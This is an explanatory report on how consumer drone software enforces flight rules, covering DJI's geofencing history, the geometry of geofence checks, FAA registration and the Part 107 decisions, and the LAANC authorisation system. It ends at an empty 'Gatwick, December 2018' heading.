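# Rules for Consumer Drone Software: Geofencing, Remote Identification and Control of Autonomous Flight

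## How a consumer drone flies and where a rule can be built in

A consumer drone is a small unmanned aircraft, usually with four propellers and a camera, that a person with almost no training can buy and fly on the same day. Software makes this possible. When the pilot pushes a stick forwards, an onboard computer works out how fast each motor must turn to move the aircraft that way without tipping it over. Every command passes through that computer, so its software can also block a command, which lets the drone enforce a rule that would otherwise depend on the police. Since 2013, manufacturers and governments in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and India have tried several ways of doing this. They have put no-fly zones into drones, published official maps for software to read, required drones to transmit their identity and, more recently, turned to locks that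 keep an unidentified drone on the ground.

### The parts of a drone

The flight controller is the onboard computer and program that keep the drone stable and carry out commands or a planned route. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, list the sensors it uses. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the drone is turning and accelerating, a magnetometer gives its heading, a barometer its height and a satellite receiver its position. The controller uses these readings to adjust the motors continuously.

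The satellite receiver matters most for a rule about where drones may fly. The Mini 5 Pro, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, combines three satellite systems (GPS, Galileo and BeiDou) and can hold its height in a hover to within about half a metre, which is more precise than any airport boundary requires. But the same drone can record its outward path and fly back along it without satellite signals, according to DJI's *FAQ* for the model. A drone may therefore be able to fly when its software has no satellite position to check against a map.

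Firmware is the software stored in the drone's own hardware. The manufacturer usually updates it. With the Mini 5 Pro, for example, a phone app prompts the user to install new versions. How much of this software an owner can see varies widely. PX4 and ArduPilot, two flight-control programs, are open source, so anyone can read and change the code. Owners of cheap ready-made drones can see the least. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) describes proprietary firmware with undisclosed memory layouts, which an investigator can study only by probing the circuit board and copying its raw memory.

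The pilot uses a hand controller and an app, which show the camera picture, the drone's position and battery status. A radio link, commonly at 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, connects them to the drone. DJI gives the Mini 5 Pro's video range as up to 20 km in open country and roughly 1.5 to 4 km in a city with strong interference. The law normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, but a drone this small is too far away to see at any of these distances, so the link works well beyond the range at which the pilot may normally fly.

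Behind the app stand the manufacturer's servers. To activate a drone, the owner must give an email address, a password and the drone's serial number, according to DJI's *You Control Your Data*. After that the servers matter less. The owner can switch on a "Local Data Mode" that disconnects the app from the internet, and DJI receives flight logs only from owners who choose to share them. (DJI excludes users in China from Local Data Mode, and stores their data in China.)

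A rule can be built into any of these places. The manufacturer can change a rule on its server within minutes, but the change will not reach a drone that is flown offline. A rule in the firmware needs no connection, but it is only as current as the last update. It is also harder to remove, at least if the manufacturer protects the firmware. DJI's drones, for example, decrypt and verify their firmware inside a secured part of the processor, which should block software from anyone else. Rout and Kumar note that manufacturers typically pre-load restrictions around airports and critical infrastructure, but they find that the authorities have few means of making a drone comply with temporary restrictions, such as a ban over a large crowd.

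### Automated flight and autonomous flight

In basic remote piloting, a person steers the drone for the whole flight. Most current camera drones can also fly parts of a trip without the pilot steering. A return-to-home function brings the drone back when the pilot asks for it or when the radio link fails. A follow-me mode keeps it close to a moving person, and a waypoint function flies it along a route the pilot planned in advance. These functions are automated, meaning that the drone follows instructions someone set beforehand, and the pilot can normally step in.

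The law defines autonomy more narrowly than advertising does. The EU's rules for drone flights, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), define an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), instead defines an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies, whereas an automatic drone flies a set route and needs a pilot ready to take over.

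These two tests can give different answers. If a drone with no clever software follows a fixed route outside radio range, the flight is autonomous under the Commission's wording because nobody can intervene. A flight in which the drone picks its own path around trees is not autonomous if the pilot can override it. The Commission's wording is binding, and Britain inherited it. Under *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, from the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), an automatic return home after the link fails does not make a flight autonomous, even though the pilot cannot intervene at the time.

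The distinction matters because EU law bars autonomous flight from its "open" category but allows automated functions there within limits. The open category is for low-risk flights that need no prior permission, and it covers most hobby use. EASA says autonomous drones are excluded because they need closer checking than the category provides for. An example of the limits on automated functions is that a C0 or C1 drone in follow-me mode must stay within 50 metres of the pilot, who must be able to take back control.

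### Warning, blocking and identifying

Software can support a flight rule by warning the pilot, by blocking the flight or by identifying the aircraft to other people.

Drone software can warn the pilot or block the flight. The warning function, legally called geo-awareness, compares the drone's position with a map of restricted areas and alerts the pilot to a likely breach, but leaves the decision to the pilot. Geofencing blocks the drone from entering a defined area or taking off inside it. With a take-off lock, the firmware keeps the drone on the ground until someone meets a legal condition, such as a registered owner or a working identity signal.

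Under Remote ID, a drone in flight transmits its identity, its position and the location of its control station or take-off point. This does not directly restrict the flight. Broadcast Remote ID (EU and UK law call it "direct") sends this information by local radio, usually Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, to any receiver in range. Network Remote ID sends it over the internet to a central or shared service, so it needs a connection.

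A manufacturer can combine these functions, and the law can require some without the others. The European Commission (2025) sets the EU's product requirements in a separate regulation, 2019/945. A class mark on the drone, from C0 to C6, shows which requirements the model meets. C0 drones weigh under 250 g and must have a built-in height limit, but they need neither Remote ID nor geo-awareness. A C1 drone, which may weigh up to 900 g, or more if it passes an impact test, needs both Remote ID and geo-awareness. The maker of a C1 drone doesn't have to install a geofence, but if it does, the geofence must not endanger the flight, and the pilot must get clear information when it stops the drone from entering an area.

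### The airspace rules that software has to represent

Air traffic controllers manage the traffic in controlled airspace, which reaches down to the ground around busy airports. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires hobby pilots to get authorisation before any flight in controlled airspace near an airport, according to its guide *Recreational Flyers & Community-Based Organizations*. *ENR 8.1 General* explains that the FAA also publishes, for each part of this airspace, the maximum height at which it can approve a drone flight without further coordination with the local controllers. In uncontrolled airspace, US hobby pilots may fly up to 400 ft (about 122 metres). The general EU limit is 120 metres.

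Even the height limit is hard to program, because EU law measures the 120 metres from the closest point of the earth's surface, while a C0 drone's built-in limit counts from the take-off point. A drone launched from a clifftop and flown out over a valley 200 metres below can be 320 metres above the ground before the limit takes effect. A drone launched from the foot of a hill will stop climbing at the limit, even where the law would let it follow the slope higher.

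Authorities also set zones where drone flight is restricted. An EU member state may ban drones from an area, require permission to fly there, or admit only drones with equipment such as Remote ID or geo-awareness. Some restrictions are temporary. The UK CAA's *Airspace restrictions for remotely piloted aircraft and drones* warns that only some flight-planning apps show these, and leaves it to the pilot to check. Software can act only on the restrictions in its flight-restriction database, a machine-readable set of the areas, heights and times in which flight is banned or subject to conditions.

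Many of the remaining duties depend on the drone's weight. In the EU, the operator, meaning the person or organisation legally responsible for the flights, must register if the drone weighs 250 g or more, or if it is lighter but has a camera and is not a toy. Britain requires an operator number for any camera drone of 100 g or more, according to the UK CAA's *Getting what you need to fly legally*. In the United States, a drone flown as a hobby must be registered if it weighs 250 g or more. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS)*, a drone flown under Part 107, the FAA's general small-drone rule, must be registered whatever its weight. Photographing a house to help sell it, for example, falls under Part 107.

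Manufacturers build drones to weigh just under these thresholds. DJI lists the Mini 5 Pro at 249.9 g. T3's *DJI Mini 5 Pro review* reports that the EU allows a 3 per cent manufacturing deviation, whereas the British and American authorities do not automatically accept the advertised weight. An extra gram or two could change the owner's legal duties.

### A 249 g drone, 3 km from an airport

Suppose that a pilot in England is about to launch a 249 g camera drone 3 km from the midpoint of an airport's longest runway, without having asked the airport for permission. The UK CAA's *Aerodromes, heliports and spaceports* defines the restricted zone as a cylinder around that midpoint, 2,000 ft high with a radius of 2 or 2.5 nautical miles (3.7 or 4.6 km), plus a strip 1 km wide that runs 5 km out from each runway end. The drone is inside the zone on either radius, so the pilot needs permission even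 to hover at head height, and the drone's low weight doesn't exempt it. A drone 3 km from the perimeter fence, however, may be outside the zone. People sometimes confuse distances like these, and a good map in the software avoids such mistakes.

A warning message on the screen may well be enough for a newcomer who did not know that the zone reached so far. It would not stop a pilot who reads it and takes off anyway, and no message appears if the map is out of date or the drone has no position fix. A drone this light may have the feature only because the manufacturer chose to include it. Britain will not require geo-awareness in the equivalent British class, UK0, until 1 January 2028, according to the government's *Explanatory Note* to the amending regulations.

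A geofence would stop the motors from starting, whether the pilot was careless or defiant. But it relies on the same map and satellite position as the warning, so it fails when they do. It can also block a lawful flight, because even a pilot with permission from the control tower could not take off unless the manufacturer had provided a way to unlock the drone.

Remote ID would allow the flight but make it traceable. A nearby police officer with a suitable phone could pick up the signal and walk over to the pilot. Someone would have to be listening and act quickly, because at the Mini 5 Pro's top speed of 18 metres per second, with its standard battery, the drone would reach the runway in under three minutes. This drone may not have to transmit at all. The UK CAA's *Remote ID (RID)* gives 1 January 2028 as the starting date for UK0 camera drones of 100 g or more, and for older models of that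 weight without a class mark. In the United States, a hobby pilot could fly it without Remote ID, but an estate agent's photographer with the same model would have to register it and therefore broadcast.

A take-off lock would keep the drone on the ground until the pilot met a condition, such as entering a valid operator number. This would stop an unregistered owner, but a registered one could still take off 3 km from the runway because the lock would not check location. If the lock needed an online check, it might also stop a registered owner from flying on an empty moor with no phone signal.

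None of the four would have much effect on a drone whose firmware leaves them out. An enthusiast can build such a drone from parts and open-source code. The EU exempts privately built drones from its product requirements, though they must still follow the flight rules.

### Who answers for the flight

If the drone takes off and an airliner has to break off its landing, several parties may have had a chance to prevent it. EU law divides the work behind a single warning on a C1 drone. The national authority must publish its zones in a common digital format. The manufacturer must provide a working alert and a way to load the data without corrupting it. The operator must keep the data up to date for the place of the flight. The pilot, who may be a different person (a child flying under a parent's registration, for example), must check the zones before take-off and obey them in the air. Often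 a separate data company also converts the authority's data and delivers it to the app, and an error at that stage would look to the pilot like unrestricted airspace.

The law leaves final responsibility with the pilot. The FAA tells hobby flyers that they are responsible for knowing the rules, and an EU pilot must respect a zone even if the software gave no warning. A geofence lets the people who wrote the firmware and drew the map make part of the pilot's decision, but the pilot remains just as liable. No pilot can intervene in an autonomous flight, and for these flights the European Commission requires the operator to allocate the pilot's tasks in advance. Each attempt to put flight rules into software has therefore had to settle who decides what the software permits and who is responsible when it fails.

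## Manufacturers build in no-fly zones, 2013 to 2016

DJI put its first no-fly zones into drones in 2013, although no law required them. American hobbyists still flew under voluntary guidelines that the FAA had issued for model aircraft in 1981. In 2025, DJI said it had introduced the zones voluntarily when there were few formal drone rules, and that regulators had since preferred other tools, such as Remote ID.

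On 9 April 2014, DJI announced firmware that added the no-fly zones to the Phantom 2, its mass-market model. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (2014) relayed the news to American hobby flyers in *DJI adds “No Fly Zones” to its Phantom 2 quadrotor*. DJI said it wanted to prevent accidental flights in restricted areas, but much of the later argument about geofencing concerns pilots who fly there on purpose.

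### The first zones

DJI (2014) sorted airports into two categories in the manual for its A2 flight controller. Category A covered major international airports such as Los Angeles and Heathrow. Each had an inner no-fly zone, where the motors would not start, and a surrounding ring with a height limit. TV Technology's *Drone Maker DJI Adds D.C. No-Fly Zone* reports that the inner zone had a radius of 1.5 miles (2.4 km) and the ring extended to 5 miles (8 km). The height limit rose from 35 ft at the ring's inner edge to 400 ft at its outer edge. Category B covered smaller airports. The DJI manual describes a 1 km no-fly zone around these and a warning to any pilot who came within a further kilometre of it.

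DJI also built no-fly zones into its route planner, Ground Station. The program stopped users from placing a waypoint within 8 km of a listed airport and treated any planned route through such an area as invalid (DJI, 2014). It could therefore reject an automated flight before takeoff.

Hobbyists disagreed about these built-in limits from the start. In a 2014 post by the Academy, Rich Hanson of its government affairs staff reminded flyers to follow the safety guidelines near airports. One reader commented that any system that takes control from the operator without giving it back is "a disaster waiting to happen". Another replied that the pilot kept control of everything except the climb, but conceded that forcing a drone down to a set ceiling could be bad.

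### The White House crash

At about three in the morning on 26 January 2015, a Phantom crashed on the South Lawn of the White House. Pogue reports in *5 Epic Drone Flying Failures* that the pilot, a Defense Department employee flying his own drone, admitted he had been drunk. By the next day, President Obama was calling for drone regulation (Geier, 2015, *Obama calls for drone regulation after White House crash*).

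DJI responded on 28 January with new firmware for the Phantom 2 series. Its press release, which sUAS News printed as *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), described a no-fly zone extending 25 km in every direction from downtown Washington. A Phantom would be unable to take off inside the zone or fly into it. An FAA notice already restricted unmanned flight there, and DJI presented the update as a way to help users comply. The company also planned to cover more than 10,000 airports and to block flights across national borders.

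A DJI spokesman told TV Technology that the Washington zone had been in preparation for some time and that the company had brought it forward after the crash. The first zones had mainly kept drones away from aircraft, whereas this one protected a building and the people in it.

DJI called the update mandatory, but Kedmey (2015), in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash*, pointed out that most owners would not have to install it. DJI also told Newsshooter that two of its more professional product lines, the Inspire 1 and the Spreading Wings, had no such restriction for the moment. The forum thread *DJI rolls back the 3.10 update* quotes a report by The Verge from 7 February that DJI had withdrawn the firmware after complaints of "unanticipated flight behavior". Siegel (2015), in *DJI rolls back buggy update that restricted D.C. flights*, wondered whether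 worries about liability had also played a part. The hurried safety update had introduced a new risk into drones that had been flying normally. Less than two weeks after the announcement, the firmware no longer prevented Phantom owners from flying in central Washington.

### GEO: live data and self-authorisation

On 17 November 2015 DJI announced a replacement called Geospatial Environment Online, or GEO. DJI (2015) promised pilots live information on temporary restrictions for the first time, including those around forest fires, stadium events and VIP travel. The map data came from AirMap, a Californian company that collected it from aviation authorities and other public bodies. GEO also added prisons, power plants and other places where a drone might cause trouble without endangering an aircraft.

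DJI divided the map into three kinds of zone. In a Warning zone, such as a protected wildlife area, the pilot saw a message and could keep flying. In an Authorization zone, typically the area around an airport, the drone would not fly until the pilot unlocked the zone. Restricted zones, such as Washington, had no unlock function.

To unlock an Authorization zone, the pilot needed a DJI account verified with a payment card or a mobile phone number. DJI did not ask for proof of permission from the airport. It told pilots they were responsible for making sure they were authorised, and it called the system "advisory only", even though the drone would not fly in these areas by default. If investigators compelled disclosure, DJI's verification partner could tell them which card or phone number was behind the account that had unlocked a given place at a given time. A pilot could still lie about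 being authorised, but would need at least a borrowed card or phone to do so anonymously.

DJI had a commercial reason to be flexible about geofencing. According to Leswing's *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (2015), 71 per cent of US government approvals for commercial drone use involved DJI hardware, and some of those customers worked in places a geofence would close. An airline, for example, might want to inspect its own planes at an airport. Brendan Schulman, the DJI vice-president who led the project, said experience had shown that strict geofencing was the wrong approach in most instances. In the same announcement, DJI answered "no" to the question of whether the law should require geofencing, saying it had found authorised operators at work in virtually every area that might seem to deserve a fence.

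DJI released a public beta of GEO for the Phantom 3 and Inspire 1 in North America and Europe on 31 December 2015. It added GEO to its standard app on 5 July 2016, with automatic updates on wildfire restrictions (DJI, 2016). In 2024 and 2025, the company replaced most of GEO's flight blocks with warnings.

### How a geofence works, step by step

Manufacturers' programs differ in detail, but the basic calculation is short. The software first gets the drone's latitude, longitude and height from the satellite receiver, which updates them several times a second. It then converts the latitude and longitude into metres east and north of a reference point, because distances are easier to calculate on a flat map.

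The software then tests whether the drone is inside a zone. For a cylinder, which looks like a circle on the map, this takes only Pythagoras' theorem. If the drone is x metres east and y metres north of the centre, its distance from the centre is √(x² + y²), and it is inside when that distance is less than the radius. For example, if the radius is 2,400 metres and the drone is 2,000 metres east and 1,400 metres north of the centre, the distance is about 2,441 metres, so the drone is about 41 metres outside.

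For a polygon, the program instead draws an imaginary straight line from the drone to a point far beyond the zone and counts how many of the polygon's sides the line crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even, because each crossing takes the line into or out of the zone. This test takes more computation, but a polygon can fit an irregular site more closely than a circle can. A circle big enough to contain a long, narrow prison, for example, also covers a lot of land on either side. DJI later adopted polygons for some restricted places to make the limits more precise.

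The program then checks height. A zone has a floor and a ceiling, and a drone below the floor does not violate the zone. The floor sloped in the ring around DJI's category A airports, so the program had to calculate the drone's distance from the airport to set the height limit.

If the software waited until the drone crossed the boundary, it would act too late, because a moving drone can't stop at once. It therefore has to start braking some way outside, at a distance called the buffer:

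buffer = v² / (2a) + v × t + e

Here v is the speed towards the boundary, a is the braking deceleration, t is the delay before braking begins, and e is the possible position error. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. If the receiver, the program and the motors take half a second to respond, the drone covers another 7.5 metres. Allowing for a position error of 5 metres brings the buffer to 35 metres. The drone in the example above, 41 metres out and heading straight for the centre, could fly about 6 metres further before the software had to act.

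Speed affects the size of the buffer most because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 metres per second, the drone would need 90 metres to stop and a buffer of 110 metres. A strong tailwind increases both distances if it weakens the braking. These distances matter little beside a five-mile airport circle, but around a prison even a 35-metre buffer may cover the public road outside.

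The last step is the response, and the right one depends on where the drone is. If it is on the ground inside a zone, the motors stay off. If it is flying outside the zone, it can brake and hover at the edge. A drone already flying inside is harder to handle, because cutting the motors would drop it on whatever is below. According to the Phantom manual (DJI, 2014), a drone that entered a no-fly zone without satellite positioning and then regained the signal would descend, land and stop its motors. In the height-limited ring, it would instead descend to 15 ft below the permitted height and hover. An automatic landing gets the drone out of the airspace but may put it down on a road or in a river.

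### Where the technique fails

Even if the drone's calculation is correct, its map may be out of date because the owner skipped an update. A current map may also differ from the law. DJI used widely recommended distances, such as five miles around an airport, without checking whether they matched the rules for a particular pilot, and it admitted in 2025 that its airport zones had not always aligned with official FAA data. Such errors can allow flight in a closed area or block it where it is lawful.

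Temporary restrictions are harder still, since they may begin and end within hours. GEO delivered them through the phone app, and at the launch DJI was still working on a way to reach customers who had no internet connection where they flew. On 21 September 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 ft above the water near Staten Island, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The drone's owner told investigators that he hadn't known of the temporary flight restriction then in force, AOPA reported in *Drone far beyond sight during Black Hawk collision*. He had also lost sight of the drone, which was more than two miles away, and hadn't known that flying it out of sight was illegal. The NTSB counted his incomplete knowledge of the rules as a contributing factor. A warning in the app might have helped him, but only if the app had received the restriction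 and he had heeded the warning.

The check fails when positioning is poor. DJI's first zones worked only when the drone had a sufficient satellite signal, which is why the Phantom manual covered cases where a drone was already inside a zone before the software detected it. A manufacturer could instead ground every drone without a good satellite fix, but that would also stop lawful flights indoors and in narrow valleys.

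Finally, a drone's owner can get around a geofence by declining the update that contains a new zone, as Engadget noted in *DJI no longer lets you fly its drones in Washington, DC* (2015), or by replacing or altering the firmware so that the check no longer applies. A geofence can therefore prevent many mistakes but do little to stop a determined offender.

### Congress considers a mandate

Some senators wanted to require every manufacturer to do what DJI had done voluntarily. On 18 June 2015 Dianne Feinstein (2015) introduced the Consumer Drone Safety Act, with Charles Schumer as co-sponsor. She told the Senate that the FAA had received more than 190 incident reports in nine months of 2014, about 25 of them near-collisions with crewed aircraft. She also read out an online review by a Phantom owner who said his drone had vanished into the clouds and estimated that it had climbed to between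 5,000 and 7,000 ft.

The bill would have required the FAA to set requirements for manufacturers. Chemical Facility Security News (2015) lists a height limit, in software or by other means, and a way to prevent unauthorised flight in protected airspace or too close to an airport. Feinstein's summary added a means for pilots and controllers to detect and identify drones, collision avoidance, and safeguards against tampering. Manufacturers would have had to update drones already sold where feasible, and the FAA could have exempted models for which a requirement was impossible or too expensive. Feinstein cited DJI's Washington update as proof that such measures were easy for consumers, but did not mention that DJI had withdrawn it in February. She also complained that the FAA had no power to make other companies do the same.

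The tampering clause drew the most pointed objection. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, generally welcomed the bill. But ITIF (2015) argued that the clause would stop hobbyists from modifying their own drones, even though such tinkering had created the technology. It proposed instead steep penalties for anyone who broke a safety rule with a drone whose safety features had been disabled. This would have left experimenters alone, but enforcement would have depended on identifying the offender, and in June 2015 hobby drones carried neither a registration number nor a Remote ID signal. It would also have let any owner lawfully remove the geofence that the bill required.

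Schulman, then a lawyer in private practice, warned that the bill could become "a rather draconian set of limits" on users and manufacturers, according to The Robot Report. By November, he was running DJI's geofencing project.

Schumer tried a second route in August 2015, when he planned to attach a geofencing requirement to the FAA's funding bill (Phillips, 2015, *Sen. Schumer Wants New Drone Technology as Airport Sightings grow*). His limits would have kept drones at least two miles from airports, below 500 ft, and away from sporting events and parades (Security Systems News, *Drone restrictions sought*). The airport limit was only slightly wider than the no-fly zone DJI already had around major airports. Leswing reported that the legislation had stalled by November, but thought this might not matter because the industry seemed ready to deal with the problem itself. A lawyer he interviewed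 suggested that companies were also acting in the hope of delaying harsher laws.

### Why the FAA declined to require geofencing

The FAA considered a geofencing mandate of its own when it wrote Part 107, its general rule for small drones. Pilots' associations, the transport unions and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, asked for one. MAPPS, an association of mapping firms, wanted every drone's firmware to contain a master database of restricted areas. The FAA refused, mostly for practical reasons, in the explanation it published with the final rule on 28 June 2016 (FAA, 2016).

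No design or performance standards for geofencing existed, so the FAA couldn't judge whether a given system was accurate or reliable. It also knew of no database that combined terrain, obstacles, restricted airspace and temporary restrictions, and it didn't know how often a drone would need updates. The agency began publishing some of the missing data in machine-readable form over the following years. Any compulsory geofence would also have needed an override for pilots with permission from air traffic control and for emergencies, when Part 107 lets pilots depart from the rules, but pilots could easily have used a simple emergency override without a valid reason.

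Cost was another objection to a mandate, because somebody would have to develop the standards, fit the equipment to new drones, retrofit or replace old ones and keep the databases current. The FAA accepted that a mandate "may provide a marginal increase to safety", but it had no data to put a value on that increase, and a presidential order allowed it to regulate only if the benefits justified the costs. The agency did not find that geofencing does not work, and it allowed operators to cite geofencing when they applied for a waiver, for example to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

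It rejected a built-in height limit for a related reason. Part 107 normally caps flights at 400 ft above the ground but lets a drone within 400 ft of a building go higher, and a simple firmware limit would have blocked that lawful flight.

The same document permitted what the FAA called autonomous flight. A drone may follow a programmed route as long as the pilot can redirect it at any moment, for instance by ordering it to climb, land or return home. EU law would call this automated flight. The FAA required human control because it had too little evidence that a drone could detect and avoid other aircraft by itself. It also did not let one pilot use automation to fly several drones at once.

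### Registration and the 250-gram line

Six months before Part 107, the FAA had taken a different approach to hobbyists by requiring them to identify themselves. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) took effect on 21 December 2015, just before a Christmas season in which the agency expected hundreds of thousands of drones to be sold. Anyone who flew outdoors with a drone weighing more than 250 grams and less than 55 pounds (25 kg) had to register. Hobbyists paid $5 for a three-year registration and marked the same number on every drone they owned. Failure to register could bring a civil penalty of up to $27,500 or, in a criminal case, a fine of up to $250,000 and up to three years in prison.

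The 250-gram threshold came from a task force the FAA had asked for advice. Its members calculated the energy of a drone falling from 500 ft, compared it with research on how much energy makes falling debris lethal, and allowed for the failure rate of small drones and the number of unprotected people in a dense city. For drones of 250 grams or less, they estimated 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths on the ground per flight hour, or fewer than one death in 20 million flight hours.

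The estimate left out collisions with aircraft because the task force had no data on the damage a drone does to an engine or propeller. The threshold therefore reflects only the danger to people on the ground, though much of the public alarm concerned airliners. Some members considered it too strict, given how rarely birds of around four pounds cause fatal crashes. All the members agreed that the FAA should not use it for flight restrictions or drone categories in later rules unless safety concerns made that necessary. The threshold is nevertheless now used well beyond registration.

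Several commenters wanted software to enforce the plan. Delair-Tech, a drone company, suggested that manufacturers install a program requiring registration before the drone would work. A Florida trade group proposed limiting each new drone until its owner had completed a course and received an unlocking code. The FAA set aside these early versions of a take-off lock as outside the scope of the rule. EPIC pointed out that a number painted on a drone identifies the owner only if someone recovers the aircraft, usually after a crash. It wanted drones to broadcast their position and their owner's details instead.

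John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule in court and argued much of his case himself. He relied on section 336 of a 2012 statute, in which Congress had said that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The statute defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft flown for recreation within the operator's sight, so the term covered new Phantom drones as well as radio-controlled balsa-wood gliders.

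The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Taylor on 19 May 2017. The FAA had argued that older law already required all aircraft to be registered and that it was merely ending its past leniency towards hobbyists. Writing for the court in *John A. Taylor v. Michael P. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) answered that the rule created a new system, with new fees and penalties, for people who had never had to deal with the agency before. The FAA also argued that registration improved safety. Kavanaugh replied that it might well do so, but that only Congress could change the statute. The court struck down the rule only for model aircraft, so commercial operators still had to register. It dismissed Taylor's separate challenge to flight restrictions around Washington because he had filed it too late.

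The reasoning applied to more than the $5 fee. While section 336 was in force, it also blocked any FAA rule requiring hobbyists' drones to carry a geofence or an identity signal.

Congress reversed the result within seven months. A clause in the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017, provided that the rules the court had vacated "shall be restored to effect", as quoted by Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who had worked on the challenge. Registration was again mandatory for hobbyists from that day, and the task force's 250-gram threshold did not change.

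## Official airspace data and digital permission, 2016 to 2021

When the FAA declined to require geofencing in June 2016, it knew of no database that such software could rely on. A backlog of flight requests soon gave it a more urgent reason to build one. Part 107, which took effect on 29 August 2016, required commercial pilots to get authorisation before flying in controlled airspace, but FAA staff could only process the requests by hand. Tens of thousands piled up, and pilots waited an average of 104 days, according to the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) Concept of Operations* (2020). For jobs such as photographing a house for sale near an airport, authorisation could come too late to be useful.

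### A height ceiling for each grid cell

The FAA began by dividing the airspace around airports into a grid. Each air traffic facility filled in a spreadsheet with the maximum height for routine approval in each cell, often 0 ft beside the runways and higher further out. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps* explains that agency staff first used the resulting maps as job aids. The FAA began publishing them in April 2017, and AOPA expected requests that stayed within the limits to get approval faster.

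A pilot needs authorization even to fly below a cell's ceiling, so flying at 80 ft in a 100 ft cell without it breaks the law. The FAA's *Section 10. UAS Facility Maps (UASFM)* tells facilities to fill in cells even where another rule bans drones altogether, such as central Washington, because the police or the military may apply to fly there. An app that read only the facility map would therefore show a usable height in places closed to almost everyone.

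The app also needs other layers, which the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) USS Performance Rules* (2025) lists with a maximum age for each. Facility maps, airspace boundaries and permanent security restrictions may be up to 24 hours old, but data on temporary restrictions may be no more than 15 minutes old, and data on stadium events no more than five. Tower hours also matter, because some control towers close at night and the airspace around them then becomes uncontrolled. If a tower works from 6 am to 10 pm, a flight planned from 8 pm to 8 am needs two authorisations, one for 8 pm to 10 pm and one for 6 am to 8 am.

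This was much of the flight-restriction database that the FAA had lacked in 2016.

### Approval in seconds

In 2016 the FAA also asked industry how to automate authorisation requests. It settled on a partnership, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), in which the agency supplies the maps and private companies deal with the pilots. This spared the FAA from managing hundreds of thousands of user accounts, and the agency hoped the companies would create a market in drone services. The companies design their own apps but must first pass the FAA's tests. The agency insists it has not delegated its authority to them. Their software applies the FAA's ceilings, and an authorisation is valid only once the FAA's system confirms it.

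Two cases from the FAA's 2020 concept document show how this works. In one, a photographer wants to photograph a property for sale four miles from San Francisco International Airport, where the ceiling is 100 ft. The photographer draws a rectangle on the app's map and asks to fly at up to 100 ft for two hours from 11 am the next day. The app finds that the rectangle is in controlled airspace and the requested height is within the ceiling, so the request qualifies for automatic approval. The photographer submits it and receives a reference number and a set of conditions.

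The conditions require the photographer to be reachable by phone throughout the flight, and the drone to return to a chosen spot inside the area and land if it loses its radio link or satellite signal. The 100 ft limit is measured from the ground, so the photographer cannot add it to the height of a building. Controllers can see the rectangle, the times and the phone number on their own map.

In the FAA's other example, a contractor wants to survey a golf course about a mile from the airport at Easton, Maryland, again at 100 ft. The ceiling there is 0 ft, so no software can approve the request. The contractor asks for "further coordination", which sends the request to the air traffic manager, who refuses it after five days. The contractor then considers asking for 10 ft instead, and the golf course looks into taking the pictures from a cherry picker.

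Further coordination is open only to Part 107 pilots, and only up to 400 ft. Under the 2025 performance rules, they must apply at least 72 hours ahead. The FAA aims to answer within 30 days but may take 90. If a request is still unanswered three hours before the planned start, it lapses. Hobbyists have needed authorisation in controlled airspace since Congress replaced section 336 in October 2018. They can now use LAANC too, but they cannot use it to request an altitude above the ceiling.

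Many flights cross several cells. If h is the requested height and c₁ to cₙ are the ceilings of the cells the flight touches, automatic approval requires

h ≤ min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

A flight at 150 ft across one cell with a 200 ft limit and another with a 100 ft limit fails this test. The pilot can keep the whole flight at or below 100 ft, or split the request and fly higher in the first cell. The company's software must also split a request that crosses from one airport's airspace into another's. It must remove any part in uncontrolled airspace before sending the rest, because the FAA may not use LAANC to collect information about flights there.

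Pilots took to the service quickly. Unmanned Airspace reported during the national rollout that LAANC had handled more than 50,000 applications and covered about 500 airports. In October 2018 the FAA approved nine more companies to process applications, according to General Aviation News' *FAA approves new providers for processing drone airspace authorizations* (2018). Wings (2022) reported that the FAA issued its millionth authorisation in early February 2022. These figures show that many people will ask permission if asking is easy, but they don't measure how many others flew without asking or whether LAANC prevented any collisions.

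LAANC sends approvals to a phone or computer, not to the drone, and the drone's firmware does not check for them. The pilot gives a name and a phone number, but a registration number is optional. The companies must block requests that one person could hardly fly, such as two flights at the same time more than 100 nautical miles (185 km) apart, but LAANC does not stop a pilot who never opens the app. The FAA's concept document describes LAANC as a service for the "well informed/well intended operator".

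### B4UFLY

Unlike LAANC, which responds to requests, B4UFLY only provides information. The FAA launched it in 2016 as its own app and later handed it to private companies. Under the performance rules, the companies must offer it free and may not ask for a login or any personal details. The user drops a pin on a map, and the app lists every restriction within two nautical miles (3.7 km), with the distance to each.

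The FAA prescribes the messages and their order of priority. A pin in a prohibited area or an active temporary restriction produces a warning. A pin in controlled airspace around an airport produces a caution and a link to LAANC. If there are no restrictions, the user sees "Clear to fly", followed by a reminder that the pilot must still assess the airspace. The companies must also tell users that they may get no advance notice of a temporary restriction.

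B4UFLY could not stop pilots who knowingly broke the rules, and by the end of 2018 governments were worried mostly about those pilots.

### Gatwick, December 2018

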